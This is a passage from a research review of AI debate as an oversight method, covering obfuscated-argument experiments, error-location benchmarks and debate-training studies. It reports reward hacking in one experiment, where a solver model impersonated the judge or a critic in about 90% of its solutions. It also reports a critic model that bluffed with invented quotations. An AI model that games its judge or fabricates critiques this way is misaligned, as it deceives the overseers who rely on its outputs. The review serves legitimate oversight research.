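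One person played both sides, so the honest debater knew everything the dishonest one knew, as two copies of a model would, but this didn't help. The honest side might still have won with the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler and perhaps more convincing. But the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, and Barnes and colleagues doubted that this would work in fields the judge doesn't understand.

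By the end of 2020, the team had changed its judges again. Workers from another online platform, Positly, had given poor verdicts, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team introduced a screening test and accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. It also added a "question-definer", someone with the same level of physics knowledge as the judges, who could tell the debaters what a puzzle's wording meant but couldn't see the debate.

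Barnes and Christiano then drew dishonest argument trees for three puzzles, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At each early branch, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every node. A reader noticed that in the ball puzzle the honest debater had doubted each part of the argument equally. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done the same, so the debater's expertise had not helped it find the mistake.

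The honest trees, including the two unfinished ones with about 30 nodes each, were hardly easier to judge. Another honest tree, for the puzzle "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes but had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of its nodes, because whoever drew the tree hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support that node. To repair that part, the honest debater would have had to account for gravity and for buoyancy in both water and air.

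There is little evidence, and it is informal. Neither write-up gives the judges' accuracy, so we can't tell how far the debates fell short of 90%. The team mostly tested its rules on itself, with contractors as debaters, and used one kind of question. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, but this is their own assessment of arguments they built. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically", with a wish that someone would try and a suggestion that models might be able to use this strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it.

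The 2019 experiments also didn't test the challenger's choice in its pure form, because the malicious debater picked among the open disputes.

Later experiments with people dropped the branching. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* mentions studies in which people debated questions about long reading passages for one or two turns. These debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, but they were so short that they left almost no room to follow a subclaim.

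### Detecting an error and locating it

Researchers can now measure separately how well language models detect a wrong argument and how well they find the wrong step. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested several of the best models of the time. The models generally struggled to locate logical mistakes, which is the challenger's job in debate, even when the mistakes were objective and unambiguous. When told where the mistake was, they performed better on all five reasoning tasks, which suggests they could repair an argument once the error had been found.

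Knowing the right answer may not be enough to find the false part either. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) reports that models fail to find the error in a student's solution even when they can see the correct one. A model with the correct solution is in much the same position as a challenger who knows that a claim is false and has to find the false subclaim.

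Researchers often test this by asking for the first wrong step in a solution. The benchmark ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does this with school, competition and olympiad problems. Most have a single final answer, so a checker can sometimes score well by knowing or working out that answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by using 80 problems from recent olympiads, mostly ones that ask for a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions, of which 200 were kept. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

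Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised checking model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task with the new proofs. Some models that scored above 60 on ProcessBench scored below 20 on the new proofs.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models. Six of their results show how far locating errors lags behind detecting them:

| Model | Telling sound proofs from flawed ones | Naming the first wrong step |
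|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.0% | 49.4% |

Each figure is a *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's success rates on sound proofs and on flawed ones. In the last column, a model succeeds on a sound proof by reporting no error and on a flawed proof by identifying the step that contains the error. A model that approves every proof scores 50%.

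Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which drops sharply when one of them is low. We can calculate the rates themselves from both averages. Llama-3.3-70B scored about 98% on one kind of proof and 1% on the other. The weaker models marked nearly every step as correct, so the 1% must be for flawed proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 52% on both kinds, finding about half of the first errors but also reporting errors in about half of the sound proofs. GPT-5's rates are about 79% and 63%, but the averages don't show which is for flawed proofs.

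The success rate on flawed proofs matters more for a debate, because a challenger has to dispute something in every round anyway, and a false alarm about a sound argument does little harm if the defender can answer it. If GPT-5 picked false subclaims as reliably as it named first errors, its chance of finding the false subclaim in all three rounds against a careful liar would be about 48% at the higher rate or 25% at the lower one. These estimates are rough. Choosing among the two or three subclaims a defender may offer per round should be easier than finding an error in these proofs, which have about nine steps each. But the errors in the proofs were accidental, and a liar would try to hide a false subclaim.

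Breaking an argument into smaller pieces does help. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, first asked GPT-5.4 to find the first error in 350 olympiad problems. The model had to name the right step, or say that the proof was correct, and did so for 72.29% of them. The researchers then built a system around the model that works like this:

1. It splits each step of the proof into small moves, such as deriving a fact or dividing the problem into cases, and records what the proof assumes before and after each move.
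2. It estimates how suspicious each move is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then concentrates on the earliest move above 0.6 and a few of the moves before it.
3. It turns each selected move into a precise statement and, where possible, translates the statement into Lean.
4. It uses the result from Lean only if the translation still means the same as the original statement.

Splitting the steps matters because a capable theorem prover can hide a mistake. If a proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, the prover may prove C from A by another route, without revealing that A doesn't imply B.

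The check on the translation gives three scores between 0 and 1, for the assumptions, the conclusion and the overall meaning, and combines them:

> faithfulness = √(assumptions × conclusion) × overall meaning

If a translation keeps the conclusion and the overall meaning but scores only 0.25 on the assumptions, its faithfulness is 0.5. The system revises a translation when its scores are too low.

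The full system got 285 of the olympiad problems right (81.43%), compared with 253 before. On 200 university-level problems, it got 84.5% right, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4 alone. The process resembles a recursive debate, which narrows a dispute until a reliable judge can settle it. However, a single system does all the searching, with no opponent, and the original proof was not written to deceive it.

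Mistakes are harder to find in unfamiliar mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 difficult proofs, ten of them clearly invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught the errors in eight of the ten. It failed when a proof presented unfamiliar false mathematics in a rigorous and plausible form. A method that checked every step failed to verify three of the valid proofs. Twenty-one proofs are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a false argument can look sound without being long.

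Engineers who build AI agents face a related problem when an agent fails after dozens or hundreds of steps and they want to know which step caused the failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a benchmark called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs and labels the decisive error in each. The benchmark's tasks include web browsing and questions about documents, images and recordings.

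Labelling such steps by hand takes a lot of work, and the right label is often unclear. The much larger Who&When Pro avoids this by starting with successful runs. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro's builders insert one error into a run and keep the altered run only if it fails. They have 12,326 such runs and know which step caused each failure. But an inserted error may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and no adversary keeps choosing where to hide it.

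*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) reports that models still can't reliably find the decisive step in a long run. People also have trouble, because identifying that step can take considerable knowledge of the field.

These benchmarks measure a skill that a challenger needs, but none involves a debate, so they don't test how a model would use that skill against a defender who chooses the decomposition.

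### Seeing a flaw and convincing the judge

A challenger that finds the false part must still state it in a way that convinces the judge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposed a way to measure whether a model detects flaws that it doesn't state. The model writes several answers to a question. One method picks the best answer using the model's own judgment of quality, and the other uses the severity of its written critiques. If the first method picks better answers, the model apparently detects flaws that it leaves out of its critiques.

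On simple tasks, the model's critiques did better than its judgments of quality, because a person checked whether each critique was valid and the judgments had no such help. This makes the two hard to compare, so the paper also considers a version without that person, in which the model has to judge whether its own critique is good.

A critic can tell that a solution is wrong and still lose the debate. Google DeepMind researchers separated these two abilities in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They gave a model fixed solutions to maths problems and trained it as a critic, using the correct answers as a guide. When the critic was rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When it was rewarded for convincing a weaker model, acting as judge, of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too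 stubborn or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

In the main experiment, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who wrote a solution to a competition problem, and Bob, who wrote a critique of it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob.

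Bob did learn to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which is close to what a challenger should do. He also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, Bob mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice or falsely claiming that she had misread the question. His valid criticisms were almost all about copying mistakes.

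Bob wrote one critique of the whole solution, and the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was correct, so these experiments don't test opponent-chosen branching. The researchers note that judging the final answer made the judge's work harder than in the theory. A flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so a judge who sees a mistake may have to solve the problem again. In a recursive debate, the judge would only have to rule on the disputed step.

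The debate format also left Bob little room to explain a subtle error. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which kept the training stable. Recursion might allow fuller explanations while keeping each round short, because the debate continues over several rounds, but they didn't try it.

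The same paper discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a different model on easier maths problems. The model's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training models to debate. Its debaters argued for answers to multiple-choice questions. No opponent chose a subclaim in either experiment.

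Carro and colleagues tested the judges instead of training the debaters. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept a false statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but didn't rise when a single AI expert argued for one answer.

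That is a real improvement on a hard test, but with only two options, 57.6% is not far above guessing. Confidence-weighted voting among several judges raised people's accuracy to 65.3%. Results for model judges were mixed. In a version without an imposed false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. In groups of identical model judges, a minority that started with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one.

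Each debater in this study had three turns of up to 100 words, and nobody picked a subclaim to continue on. The study therefore measured how persuasive complete arguments are, but didn't test whether judges do better when the dispute narrows. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats a single expert when the judge's ability is above some threshold, which may explain part of the variation among models.

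### The one attempt to train a recursive version

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models on prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Their debates branched, but the defender chose the branch, as that protocol requires. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the leaves by majority vote.

The researchers trained the estimator on its *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability it gave and the truth (1 if the subclaim was true, 0 if false). An estimator that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. They updated the estimator five times for every update to the defender.

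Neither the estimator nor the defender learned much. With a one-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the defender's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the defender's behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate, the defender's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator put almost every probability near 50% even though it could read the passage.

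Guan and Hou conclude that, for structural reasons, standard training can't learn the behaviour that the theory's incentives should produce. Their experiments can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the models were too small to split up a claim sensibly. They list small models and shallow trees among the study's limitations. If the subclaims don't imply the claim, the existence argument doesn't apply, and an estimator has nothing useful to learn from them.

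They also didn't test with deliberately hidden flaws. They recommend adding such a test only after training becomes stable, and first checking that the judge's verdicts are reliable and that the subclaims follow from one another. Their design included a comparison with the older rule, in which a challenger attacks the subclaim it thinks is most likely to be wrong, but they report no results from that comparison.
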